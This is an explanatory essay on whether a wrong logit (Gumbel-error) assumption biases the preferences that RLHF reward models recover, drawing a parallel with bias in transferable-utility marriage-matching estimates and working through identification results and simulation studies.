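# Does a wrong logit assumption bias the preferences recovered by reward models, as it biases transferable-utility matching estimates?

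## The logit assumption in matching and in reward models

A reward model is a neural network that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. Developers of language models fit it to human comparisons such as "response A is better than response B", then train the language model to write responses that score well. Economists face a similar problem when they use records of who married or worked for whom to estimate how much value a match between two kinds of people creates. In both cases, people choose partly for reasons that the analyst doesn't observe. Economists and engineers usually treat these reasons as independent random draws from the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. This is the logit assumption, and it leads to very simple formulas.

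The logit assumption may also be false. In simulated matching markets, assuming the wrong error distribution leaves an error in the estimated value of matches that more data do not remove. A wrong assumption about the random part of choice also biases the gaps between rewards that a reward model recovers, however many comparisons annotators supply. But the model often still ranks the responses correctly, and much of the error is in scale, with all gaps too large or too small by roughly the same factor.

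Reward models and transferable-utility matching both draw on the choice models that the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1974. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that the standard reward model is a binary logit and traces it to McFadden's work. Choo and Siow (2006), in *Who Marries Whom and Why*, applied his model to both sides of a marriage market.

### One chooser and two options

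In a random utility model, a chooser picks the option with the highest sum of a systematic value, which the analyst wants to estimate, and a random error, which the analyst does not observe. When an annotator compares responses A and B to the same prompt, the systematic values are the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the errors are $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$. The annotator prefers A when $r_A + \varepsilon_A > r_B + \varepsilon_B$, or equivalently when $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < r_A - r_B$. The probability that the annotator prefers A therefore depends on the rewards only through the gap $r_A - r_B$. The link function, which converts this gap into a probability, is the cumulative distribution function of $\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A$, so choosing a distribution for the errors also determines the link.

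The error can be interpreted in several ways. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats it as an annotator's bias for or against a particular response. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a population in which each agent draws their own error, but the algebra is the same in both cases.

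Under the logit assumption each error is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Write $d$ for the reward gap $r_A - r_B$, and suppose for a moment that $\varepsilon_A$ has come out at some value $t$. Then A wins if $\varepsilon_B$ is below $t + d$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$, weighted by the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$, gives

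$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-t}\exp\left(-e^{-t}(1+e^{-d})\right)dt.$$

The substitution $u = e^{-t}$ turns this into the integral of $e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}$ from zero to infinity, and that integral is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a model with this choice probability is a Bradley-Terry model. A gap of zero means even odds, while A wins 73 per cent of the time at a gap of 1, 88 per cent at 2 and 95 per cent at 3. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) lists this step as one of two useful features of the distribution. The other is that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, which keeps the formulas simple when a chooser has many options, as people in a marriage market do.

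Other error distributions give other link functions. If the difference between the errors is normal, the link is the normal cumulative distribution function and the model is Thurstone's, which economists call probit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* says the logistic curve is usually preferred because it fits data better and is mathematically convenient. The works it cites for this come from the literature on rating chess players, so the better fit may not carry over to people comparing chatbot responses.

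*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the Gumbel error a scale parameter $\tau$, and the choice probability depends only on the ratio of the reward gap to $\tau$. Doubling every reward and every error would leave every choice unchanged, so the absolute size of a reward cannot be recovered from comparisons. The usual practice is to set $\tau$ to 1, which makes the spread of the errors the unit of reward. A Gumbel variable with unit scale has variance $\pi^2/6$, according to EPFL lecture notes on discrete choice. The difference of two such variables has twice that variance and a standard deviation of about 1.81, so a Bradley-Terry gap of 1 is a little over half a standard deviation of the noise.

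### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how developers put this to work. They take a language model and attach a small linear layer that outputs one number, the score $r_\theta(x, y)$ of response $y$ to prompt $x$. For each human comparison, with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the choice the annotator actually made:

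$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\right).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 0.13 when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over the dataset. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for this step.

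Suppose that annotators compared the same two responses, A and B, a hundred times and A won 73 times. The total loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.73$, so the fitted reward gap is about 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, in general, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the human labels and the model's predicted labels. Training therefore fits win rates, and the logistic curve converts each fitted win rate into a reward gap. If the true link has a different shape, a flexible enough network can still predict the correct win rate for every pair it has seen, but the reward gaps will be wrong. Good accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that the gaps are right.

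In real datasets, annotators see most pairs once or a few times rather than a hundred times, so the network has to pool information across similar prompts. This makes the fitted win rates less exact, but it does not change how the loss converts a win rate into a gap.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change it. Rawat adds that comparisons identify reward differences only for the kinds of responses that annotators compared.

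The scores then become the target for a second round of training. The language model, which this literature calls the policy, learns to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from (the reference model). The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models multiplied by a weight $\beta$, and Lambert describes much of the research on this stage as a matter of how to spend a limited "KL budget". The policy that solves the problem exactly has a simple form:

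$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Rawat gives a toy case with two actions. If the reference policy takes the better action 60 per cent of the time, the reward gap is 1.5 and the weight is 0.5, then the optimal policy takes the better action 97 per cent of the time. The reward gap enters the exponent, so a mistake about its size could matter even when the actions are ranked correctly.

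Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The weighted log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability takes the place of the reward. The loss is still the Bradley-Terry loss, so the method keeps the logit assumption. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) proves the Gumbel-to-logistic step for these implied rewards.

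### Matching when partners can share the value

The economists' version of the problem has two sides, conventionally men and women, though they could also be firms and workers. Each person matches with one person from the other side or stays single. A match creates a joint value, and under transferable utility the two partners can divide it however they like. A person who brings less to a match can make up for it by accepting a smaller share.

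The analyst sees only each person's type, such as education level or age group, and the number of couples formed between men of type $x$ and women of type $y$ ($\mu_{xy}$), of men of type $x$ who stayed single ($\mu_{x0}$), and of women of type $y$ who stayed single ($\mu_{0y}$). The analyst usually cannot see the shares that partners agreed on.

To get from counts to values, economists assume separability. In the notation of Chiappori, Nguyen and Salanié (2026), in *The Econometrics of Matching with Transferable Utility*, the joint value of a match between a particular man $i$ of type $x$ and a particular woman $j$ of type $y$ is

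$$\tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \Phi_{xy} + \varepsilon^i_y + \eta^j_x.$$

The first term is the systematic surplus, which depends only on the two types and is the quantity to estimate. The second term is the man's error, which reflects how much he in particular likes women of type $y$, and the third is the woman's error for men of type $x$. No term depends on $i$ and $j$ together, so the unobserved traits of the two partners do not interact. Chiappori and colleagues show how strong this restriction is with an example of 1,000 couples in which both partners went to college. Under separability, shuffling the 1,000 husbands among the 1,000 wives would leave nobody better or worse off.

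The payoff is that a two-sided market breaks up into many one-sided choices. A man compares types of partner (and staying single), with a price attached to each type, and a woman does the same. Choo and Siow then assumed Gumbel errors on both sides. With many people of each type, the logit formula says that the logarithm of the number of men who choose a type, relative to the number who stay single, equals the systematic gain from that choice. Let $a_{xy}$ be the man's systematic gain from the match before any transfer, $g_{xy}$ the woman's, and $t_{xy}$ the transfer from him to her. Then

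$$\log \mu_{xy} = \log \mu_{x0} + a_{xy} - t_{xy}, \qquad \log \mu_{xy} = \log \mu_{0y} + g_{xy} + t_{xy}.$$

Both equations have the same left-hand side because, in equilibrium, transfers adjust until the number of men who want such a match equals the number of women who do. Adding the two equations cancels the unobserved transfer. The surplus is the sum of the two gains, $\Phi_{xy} = a_{xy} + g_{xy}$, so

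$$\Phi_{xy} = \log \frac{\mu_{xy}^2}{\mu_{x0}\,\mu_{0y}}.$$

In words, the surplus of types $x$ and $y$ is the logarithm of the number of couples squared, divided by the number of single men times the number of single women. (Choo and Siow report half this quantity, the gain per partner.)

Their sample had 16.0 million unmarried men and 19.6 million unmarried women in 1970, and 3.24 million marriages over 1971 and 1972. If we treat all men as one type and all women as another, which is much cruder than their age groups, 12.76 million men and 16.36 million women stay single and the surplus is about −3.0. The same calculation for a decade later gives about −3.7, which fits their finding that the gains to marriage for young adults fell substantially. The negative sign means that staying single had the higher systematic value for a typical pair over those two years, and that those who married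 did so because their errors outweighed the difference. The surplus is measured in units of the spread of a Gumbel error, as a Bradley-Terry reward is.

Economists often care more about complementarity than about the surplus of any one pair of types. With two types on each side, complementarity is the total surplus of the two like-with-like matches minus that of the two mixed matches, $\Phi_{11} + \Phi_{22} - \Phi_{12} - \Phi_{21}$. It determines whether people tend to marry their own type. Under the logit assumption, the counts of singles cancel out, so it depends only on how couples are distributed across the four kinds of match.

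All of this depends on what the analyst assumes about the errors. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) says that a complete matching table, singles included, can identify the surplus "under the maintained heterogeneity structure", that is, given those assumptions. There are good reasons to doubt the usual logit assumption that the errors are independent. Galichon, Jacquet and Salakhutdinov (2025), in *Transferable Utility Matching Beyond Logit*, consider types that combine education with an urban or rural background. A person with an unusual liking for highly educated urban partners probably also has an unusual liking for highly educated rural ones, but independent errors rule out this correlation. They think the assumption is popular in large part because it gives closed-form formulas, and this seems right.

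### Four things that "bias" could mean

A recovered reward can be wrong in different ways, and some of them are much worse than others.

- The order can be wrong, so that the model scores B above A although A has the higher systematic value.
- The scale can be wrong. All gaps come out multiplied by the same constant, a scale distortion. Since rewards have no natural unit, this only becomes an error relative to some fixed yardstick, such as the weight $\beta$ on the KL penalty.
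- The ratios of gaps can be wrong, a shape distortion. One improvement looks four times as valuable as another when it is really three times as valuable, and no change of unit repairs that.
- The resulting policy can be wrong, in that training on the recovered reward moves probability to different responses than training on the true one would. This overlaps with the other three without coinciding with any of them, because a developer who tunes $\beta$ by trial and error may cancel a scale distortion without noticing it.

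A small calculation shows how the first three differ. Suppose the difference between annotators' errors is actually normally distributed, and there are three prompts, each with one pair of responses. The true gaps between the responses are 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations of that difference. A developer with unlimited comparisons learns the three win rates exactly and uses the logistic curve to convert them into estimated gaps.

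| True gap | Win rate of the better response | Gap under Bradley-Terry | Same gap divided by 1.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 3.76 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 99.87% | 6.61 | 3.96 |

The better response comes out ahead in every pair, and the three gaps are in the right order. Most of the discrepancy is scale. The recovered numbers are all larger than the true ones, and dividing them by 1.67 removes a good part of the difference. The remaining distortion is in shape and grows with the gap, so the largest gap is recovered as about four times the smallest when it is actually three times. This is a favourable case because everybody has the same link and each pair has its own prompt, so it shows that order can survive a wrong link, not that it always will.

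The example assumes unlimited data to separate bias from sampling noise. Bias here means the distance between the truth and the value an estimate approaches as the data grow without limit. Sampling noise is the scatter of estimates around that limit in a finite dataset, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. Galichon and colleagues saw both in one simulation, where the estimation error fell below 1 per cent under the right error distribution but levelled off near 7 per cent under the wrong one.

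Noise can still be the larger problem in practice. Chiappori and colleagues calculate how many marriages are needed to estimate complementarity with a standard error of 0.1 in the simplest possible market, with two types on each side and no data on singles. Even in the best case, in which all four kinds of couple are equally common, it takes 6,400. If one kind makes up only 1 per cent of marriages, their formula implies more than 40,000.

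Pairwise comparisons behave in a similar way. For a single pair of responses judged $n$ times, the standard error of the fitted Bradley-Terry gap is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the win rate. At even odds, 400 judgements give a standard error of 0.1. The pair in the last row of the table needs about 74,000 to reach the same precision, because annotators rarely pick the worse response. The shape distortion is also largest in that row, so a developer with an ordinary dataset would have trouble distinguishing it from noise using lopsided pairs alone.

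## Identification theory for matching and why the surplus depends on the assumed errors

The estimated surplus depends on the assumed error distribution, even if an economist knows exactly how many people of each type married each type of partner or stayed single. *Cupid's Invisible Hand* (Galichon and Salanié, 2021) shows how by deriving a formula for the surplus that works for almost any error distribution. It keeps the assumptions of separability and a large market but drops the Gumbel distribution.

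### The surplus as the slope of an entropy

A matching is stable if nobody would rather be single and no two people would rather be with each other than with their current partners. When partners can divide value freely, the stable matching is also the one that creates the most total value. Galichon and Salanié split this total into two parts. One is the systematic surplus of all the couples. The other is the value that people get from their errors, that is, from acting on tastes the economist doesn't see. The market therefore maximises

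$$\sum_{x,y}\mu_{xy}\Phi_{xy} + \mathcal{E}(\mu),$$

and they call the second term the generalised entropy of the matching.

Many different sets of individuals could fill a table of how many men of each type marry women of each type. The generalised entropy is the highest total error value that any way of filling the table can reach. If 60 of 100 men are to marry, for instance, the total is highest when the 60 are those who most prefer marriage to single life. With Gumbel errors, the function reduces to the ordinary entropy of information theory, but other error distributions give other functions.

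At the maximum, a small change to the table brings no gain. One more couple of types $x$ and $y$ adds $\Phi_{xy}$ to the first term and changes the entropy by its derivative, so the two must cancel:

$$\Phi_{xy} = -\frac{\partial \mathcal{E}}{\partial \mu_{xy}}(\mu).$$

The surplus equals the error value lost across the market when the last couple of that kind forms. With Gumbel errors, the derivative is Choo and Siow's formula.

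The economist observes the table but not the entropy function, which comes entirely from the assumed distribution. There is one equation for each unknown surplus, so each assumed distribution gives exactly one set of surpluses, and that set reproduces the table perfectly. Two economists who assumed different distributions would report different surpluses, and both would match every count. A perfect fit in a single market is therefore no evidence for the logit assumption or any alternative.

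### A market with one type on each side

The dependence is easiest to see when there is only one type of man and one type of woman, in equal numbers, so that each person just chooses between marriage and single life. Let $\delta$ be a man's error for single life minus his error for marriage, let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function of $\delta$, and let $U$ be his systematic gain from marriage after any transfer. He marries if $\delta < U$. If a share $p$ of men marry, then $p = F(U)$ and $U = F^{-1}(p)$. The same share of women marry, and if their errors have the same distribution, their systematic gain is $F^{-1}(p)$ too. The surplus is the sum of the two gains:

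$$\Phi = 2F^{-1}(p).$$

The entropy gives the same answer. The men who marry are the share $p$ with the lowest $\delta$, and their marriages reduce error value by $\int_0^p F^{-1}(q)\,dq$ per man. The derivative of this loss with respect to $p$ is $F^{-1}(p)$, and adding the women's side doubles it to $2F^{-1}(p)$.

Now suppose 90 per cent marry. Under the logit assumption, $F^{-1}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This equals $\log 9 = 2.20$, so the surplus is 4.39. If the errors are instead normal with the same variance, $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 1.81. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so $F^{-1}(p)$ is 2.32 and the surplus is 4.65.

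| Share married | Surplus with logit errors | Surplus with normal errors | Logit relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.92 | −12% |
| 90% | 4.39 | 4.65 | −5% |
| 99% | 9.19 | 8.44 | +9% |

If the errors are normal, an economist who assumes logit understates the surplus in the first two markets and overstates it in the third. The bias changes sign when about 96 per cent marry. The sign changes because the logistic distribution has a taller centre and heavier tails than a normal distribution with the same variance. Near the centre, a small surplus brings many people into marriage, but in the tail more people very strongly prefer single life, and bringing them in takes a larger surplus.

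The change of sign depends on giving the two distributions the same variance, which is an arbitrary choice of unit. An economist could instead rescale the normal errors so that the two surpluses agree at 60 per cent. The normal values would then be 0.81, 4.10 and 7.45, and logit would overstate the surplus in both of the other markets. Rescaling does not change the ratios, however. The surplus at 99 per cent is 11.3 times the surplus at 60 per cent under logit, and 9.2 times under normal errors. This difference in shape would affect conclusions about change over time. With normal errors, a rise in marriage from 60 to 90 per cent reflects about the same gain in surplus as a rise from 90 to 99 per cent (3.73 against 3.79 in the original equal-variance units). With logit errors, the second gain is a third larger than the first.

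The order of the three markets does not depend on the assumed distribution, because $F^{-1}$ is always increasing. Each side of this market faces the same kind of choice as an annotator choosing between two responses, and $F^{-1}$ is the inverse of the link function.

### Leaving the distribution open

An economist can learn nothing about the surplus from a single market without assuming an error distribution. Gualdani and Sinha (2020) prove in *Partial identification in matching models for the marriage market* that any set of surpluses is consistent with the observed matches under some error distribution. In the one-type market, for example, if 60 per cent of men marry, their systematic gain could be 10, provided that 60 per cent of them have a $\delta$ below 10, or −5, provided that 60 per cent have a $\delta$ below −5.

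Restrictions weaker than logit can rule some of this out. If $\delta$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, a marriage rate above one half implies a positive systematic gain, though the gain could still be any positive number. Gualdani and Sinha work out which surpluses each of several such restrictions allows in a market with two types on each side and known true values.

Assuming only that the errors are independent of a person's own type left complementarity unbounded in both directions, even when the true errors were Gumbel. Assuming that the differences between errors are symmetric gave complementarity a positive lower bound in two of the three examples. The tightest bounds on the surplus itself came from assuming that the error differences have the same joint distribution whichever option the chooser compares with the rest. None of the restrictions gave complementarity an upper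 bound in any example, and none determined its sign in the remaining example, where the errors were drawn from a mixture of normal distributions and the types were very unequal in number.

These assumptions are much weaker than logit, so wide bounds aren't surprising. Somewhat stronger assumptions can determine the sign of some complementarities, which is enough to answer some questions. Gualdani and Sinha cite a result by Bryan Graham that independent errors with a common distribution suffice for this, whatever that distribution is.

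Chiappori, Salanié and Weiss concluded in 2017, using logit errors, that Americans' tendency to marry people with a similar education had strengthened at every education level, especially among college graduates. Gualdani and Sinha reanalysed the same census data, with about 1.5 million couples, without the logit assumption for six cohorts of men born between 1940 and 1966. The data were uninformative about educational sorting for the cohorts up to 1950, but showed positive sorting at every level for the 1966 cohort. The intervals for the strength of sorting had no upper limit in any cohort, so sorting could have risen or fallen.

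Gualdani and Sinha suggest that the logit assumption may explain the 2017 study's finding. That is possible, but they also relaxed other assumptions. The 2017 study required the surplus to follow simple trends across cohorts, whereas they let both the surplus and the error distribution change freely from one cohort to the next. Their result shows that the rise depends on assumptions, but not how much of it depends on logit in particular. It also isn't evidence that sorting failed to rise.

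### What other markets and simpler surpluses add

Data from several markets can help to separate the error distribution from the surplus, if the economist is willing to assume that some things stay the same across markets. Take the one-type market again. In one town there are equal numbers of men and women, and 90 per cent of each marry. A second town has the same surplus and the same error distribution, but men outnumber women so heavily that only 60 per cent of men marry. The men's and women's systematic gains must still add up to the same surplus, so

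$$F^{-1}(0.6) + F^{-1}(p_w) = 2F^{-1}(0.9),$$

where $p_w$ is the share of women who marry in the second town. Logit errors imply that 1.8 per cent of these women stay single. Normal errors imply 1.0 per cent, whatever their variance. A sample of a few thousand women could distinguish the two, but only if the surplus really is the same in both towns. If it differs a little, the economist could mistake that difference for evidence about the errors.

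In practice, the main weakness of pooling markets is that most studies treat consecutive years as separate and independent markets, which, as Gualdani and Sinha point out, is often hard to justify.

The alternative is to use one market and restrict the surplus, for example by making it a simple function of the partners' ages. This leaves fewer unknowns than equations, so different error distributions no longer all fit perfectly. Galichon and Salanié did this with part of Choo and Siow's data from the early 1970s, covering people aged 16 to 40. They first fitted several hundred forms of the surplus with logit errors and chose among them with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They then kept the chosen form and changed the error distribution.

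Allowing the spread of the errors to differ by sex and by men's age improved the log-likelihood by 37.5 points, a clear gain for two extra parameters. The estimated spread for men rose from 0.28 at age 18 to 0.72 at 25, in units where it is 1 at age 28, whereas the standard logit model makes it the same at every age. Men's estimated share of the surplus also rose much more steeply with age at marriage than under the standard model. However, Galichon and Salanié selected the form of the surplus while assuming logit errors, so a different form might have favoured different errors.

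Jeremy Fox's maximum-score estimator doesn't require choosing an error distribution. It compares the total systematic surplus of two observed couples with the total if they swapped partners, and picks the surplus parameters for which the observed couples have the higher total in as many comparisons as possible. Galichon and Salanié explain that the method relies on a "rank-order property", under which arrangements with a higher total systematic surplus occur more often. Because the estimator uses only which arrangement has the higher surplus, it doesn't need to convert frequencies into surpluses.

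The estimator recovers less of the surplus because any part that depends on only one partner cancels in the swap, leaving only complementarities. If the surplus is $\beta_1$ times the product of the partners' education plus $\beta_2$ times the product of their incomes, then doubling both coefficients leaves every comparison unchanged. The estimator can therefore recover the ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ but not the size of either coefficient in units of the errors. The rank-order property also requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the options would not change their joint distribution. Many models with correlated errors violate this condition.

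With enough markets, economists can recover part of the error distribution. Fox and Yang (2012), in *Unobserved Heterogeneity in Matching Games*, assume the economist observes something about each possible match, such as the distance between two firms, that shifts its value by a known amount. This quantity must vary widely and be unrelated to the unobserved part of the value. As it varies from market to market, changes in who matches with whom reveal the distribution of what Fox and Yang call unobserved complementarities. For two firms on each side, an unobserved complementarity is the unobserved value of one way of pairing them minus that of the other.

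Identifying the full distribution of unobserved match values requires data on unmatched firms as well as matched ones. The reason, which goes back to Gary Becker's work on marriage in the 1970s, is that different joint values can produce the same sorting. If partners have traits $x$ and $y$, for example, the joint values $2xy$ and $-(x-y)^2$ produce the same sorting because they differ only by terms that each depend on only one partner. If everyone marries, data on who married whom can't distinguish the two. Chiappori and colleagues note the same limit for the systematic surplus in a single market without data on singles.

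### Errors that share an attribute

The errors considered so far had the wrong distribution but were independent across options. Independence is harder to defend when a type combines several attributes, as in the earlier example of education and urban or rural background. Galichon and colleagues model the resulting correlation by adding an error for the partner's education level to an error for the partner's background. If the two parts are independent and have equal variance, the errors for a college-educated urban partner and a college-educated rural partner have a correlation of one half. Errors for partners who differ in both attributes are uncorrelated. The logit assumption becomes less plausible as a dataset records more attributes, because more types overlap in this way.

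The nested logit model, which lets errors be correlated within groups of options, shows how much the assumed errors can matter. Suppose that 50 per cent of men of some type marry women without a degree, 30 per cent marry urban graduates, 10 per cent marry rural graduates and 10 per cent stay single. Under ordinary logit, these men's systematic gain from marrying an urban graduate exceeds that from marrying a rural graduate by $\log(30/10) = 1.10$. If the two kinds of graduate share a group, the nested model that Galichon and Salanié work through multiplies this gap by $\lambda$, which is 1 for independent errors and falls towards 0 as the correlation rises. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the gap is 0.55. Men who care a lot about education see the two kinds of graduate as close substitutes, so a small systematic difference can produce a large difference in numbers. An economist who ignores the correlation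 will therefore overestimate the systematic difference. The gain from a partner without a degree, relative to staying single, is the same in both models, so this is again a shape distortion.

The two models also predict different outcomes if the urban graduates left the market. Under ordinary logit, the men who would have married them spread over the remaining options in proportion to those options' existing shares, so only one in seven turns to a rural graduate. In the nested model with $\lambda = 0.5$, half do. Both figures hold the other gains fixed, before transfers adjust. The two models fit the original shares equally well, but choosing the wrong one could easily mislead an economist about the effects of a policy.

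Data on age give little evidence that such correlations are strong in practice. Galichon and Salanié allowed a person's errors for partners of nearby ages to be correlated, which seems reasonable, but the log-likelihood rose by only half a point. The estimated correlations were small, though they still visibly changed the substitution patterns. The results might differ for education and region.

### Does a large market make the errors logit?

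Menzel (2013) argues in *Large Matching Markets as Two-Sided Demand Systems* that choice probabilities should approach the logit form as the number of available partners grows, even if individual errors are not Gumbel. In his model, each person has a separate error for every individual they might marry, instead of one error for each type. Someone with thousands of possible partners will usually choose one for whom their error is exceptionally high, so the choice depends on the upper tail of the error distribution. For a wide class of distributions, including the normal, the largest of many independent draws behaves approximately like a Gumbel variable.

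Menzel needs further assumptions to get a sensible limit. Single life has to become more attractive as the market grows, because otherwise almost everyone would eventually find someone they preferred to staying single. The spread of the errors also has to change with market size, at a rate that depends on the tail of their distribution, or observed characteristics would come to determine matches entirely or not at all.

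Menzel's argument doesn't justify the logit assumption in transferable-utility matching, because it assumes that partners cannot bargain over how to share the value of a match. If they could, the transfers would depend on both partners' errors, and their net payoffs would be correlated. Menzel says that the independence the argument needs "cannot be reconciled with the standard transferable utility model". The argument also needs many alternatives. In Choo and Siow's model a market can contain millions of people, but each of them chooses among a fixed and often small number of types, with one error for each type. In the one-type market there are only two options, and adding more people makes the marriage rate more precise without bringing normal errors closer to logit. An annotator who compares two responses also has only two options, so Menzel's limit gives no reason to expect a logistic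 link there either.

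## Simulated markets with a known surplus

Researchers don't know the true surplus in real marriage data, so they can't measure how far a wrong error distribution has moved the estimate. In a simulated market, they choose the surplus and the errors, let the simulated people match, and compare the estimate with the truth. Galichon and colleagues tested the logit assumption this way and found a lasting bias. Chiappori and colleagues tested separability instead, and their results are more reassuring.

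### Estimating the surplus without the logit formula

An economist comparing error distributions needs an estimator that works for any of them, but Choo and Siow's formula works only for independent Gumbel errors. Galichon and colleagues replace the formula with simulated people.

They first assume that the surplus is a weighted sum of known features of a match, such as whether the partners have the same education:

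$$\Phi_{xy} = \sum_k w_k\,\phi_{xyk}.$$

The economist observes the features $\phi$ and estimates the weights $w$ by moment matching, which means choosing the weights for which the model predicts the same total of each feature as in the data. If both spouses have the same education in 500 of the observed couples, the model must also predict 500 such couples. *Estimating Separable Matching Models* (Galichon and Salanié, 2022) shows that, with Gumbel errors, moment matching is equivalent to a Poisson regression, which standard statistical packages can run without simulation.

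For other distributions, the computer draws errors for each simulated man and woman from whatever distribution the economist assumes. It then assigns people to partner types or to single life so that their total error value is as high as possible, subject to two kinds of constraint. For each pair of types, the number of men who marry women of that type must equal the number of women who marry men of that type, and the total of each feature must equal its total in the data. The estimated weight on a feature is the amount by which the maximum total error value would fall if the required total of that feature rose by one unit (the Lagrange multiplier on that constraint). The surplus is the slope of the generalised entropy for the same reason, but this method needs no formula for the entropy.

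When 60 per cent of each side marry in the market with one type on each side, the simulation draws many values of $\delta$, the error for single life minus the error for marriage, and assigns marriage to the 60 per cent of people with the lowest values. One more marriage would reduce the total of the errors by the cut-off value of $\delta$ for men plus the cut-off value for women, and this sum is the estimated surplus. With enough draws, it equals the surplus given by $2F^{-1}(p)$ for the same error distribution.

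The largest simulated assignment problem had 102,400 women and 76,800 men, who could form nearly 8 billion couples. Under separability, the computer only has to track which type each person marries, which leaves about 2.4 million variables. Galichon and colleagues' algorithm starts with everyone single, then repeatedly adds to each person's options the partner type they would most like at the current transfers. It stops when nobody wants a type outside their options. In speed tests it was up to 25 times faster than a leading commercial solver, taking about 2 minutes on one large problem instead of 42. Computational convenience is therefore a weaker reason for assuming logit errors than it used to be.

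### Normal errors mistaken for Gumbel errors

The test of the logit assumption used simulated markets with 15 types of women, 10 types of men and five weights to estimate. The smallest market had 400 women and 300 men, and the population doubled at each step until it was 256 times as large. There were 100 trials at each of the nine sizes. Each trial drew the weights, the features and a set of normal errors with variance 0.01, then computed the stable matching. It then estimated the weights from the matching table twice, once with newly drawn normal errors and once with Gumbel errors of the same mean and variance.

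The typical distance between the estimated and true weights (the normalised root-mean-square error) ended below 1 per cent with normal errors but settled at about 7 per cent with Gumbel errors. In the Gumbel case, the estimation error levelled off while the population was still doubling, so the remaining error was bias rather than sampling noise.

The equal variances are important because the surplus is measured in units of the errors. Gumbel errors with twice the standard deviation would have made all the weights roughly twice as large. The standard logit formula assumes a standard deviation of 1.28, whereas the true errors had one of 0.1, so using it without adjustment would have inflated the weights about thirteenfold. The test would then have detected little except a mismatch of units. With equal variances, the two distributions differ only in shape, as the normal is symmetric and the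 Gumbel has a longer upper tail.

But assuming the wrong shape for the errors can still put the surplus on the wrong scale. Suppose people choose among several options of equal systematic value, and one option then becomes slightly better. The number of people who switch to it depends on the error distribution, so the gap in value that an economist infers from a given number of switchers does too. If the errors are normal but the economist assumes Gumbel errors of the same variance, the economist understates small gaps by about 12 per cent when there are two options and is nearly right when there are three. With eleven options, as each woman in this simulation had (ten types of men and single life), the economist overstates small gaps by about 36 per cent. When there are many options, people usually choose one for which their error is unusually high. The Gumbel distribution's long upper tail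 spreads these high errors further apart, so a small improvement attracts fewer people, and it takes a larger gap to explain the same number of switchers.

The options in the simulation differed in value, so this calculation doesn't predict the 7 per cent. But it suggests that the size of the bias depends a lot on the market, and that 7 per cent is not a general estimate of the harm from assuming logit.

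The 7 per cent figure also combines five weights. It could mean that every weight was 7 per cent too high, which would be a scale distortion, or that some were too high and others too low, which would be a shape distortion. Galichon and colleagues don't report the weights separately, and they tried only one wrong distribution and one error variance. Their simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether the bias distorts scale or shape, although it is good evidence that the bias persists in large markets.

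### A missing error for each couple

Chiappori and colleagues kept Gumbel errors and broke separability. In their simulated markets, the joint value of a match between man $i$ and woman $j$ is

$$\tilde{\Phi}_{ij} = \Phi_{xy} + \tau\left(\varepsilon^i_y + \eta^j_x\right) + \sigma\nu_{ij}.$$

The new term $\nu_{ij}$ is an error specific to each couple, such as one from a shared sense of humour. The fitted model leaves it out. As $\sigma$ rises, $\tau$ falls to keep the total error variance constant, and the couple-specific error makes up a share $\sigma^2/2$ of that total. The simulations covered shares from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 20 percentage points.

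Each market had 500 men and 500 women with either a high-school or a college education. In half of the scenarios, the two education groups were equal in size. In the other half, 375 women and 125 men had been to college. The true surplus was 0.5 for two high-school partners, 1.0 for a mixed couple, and either 1.6 or 2.5 for two college partners, which makes the complementarity either 0.1 or 1.0. There were 24 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each, and the researchers estimated the surplus in every dataset as if the market were separable and logit.

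The estimated surplus of each kind of couple was too high, and the bias grew as the couple-specific error made up more of the variance. True values lay between 0.5 and 2.5, but the estimates were so high that Chiappori and colleagues needed axes running to about 10 to plot them. The estimated complementarity had very little bias, even when the couple-specific error made up 60 per cent of the variance.

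They attribute this to the number of people who marry. A couple-specific error gives everyone more chances to find an unusually good match, so fewer people stay single. The number of singles is in the denominator of the logit formula, so having fewer singles raises the estimated surplus. But the couple-specific error is unrelated to education, so it should make all four kinds of couple more common by roughly the same proportion. The number of singles and a common proportional increase both cancel out of the complementarity.

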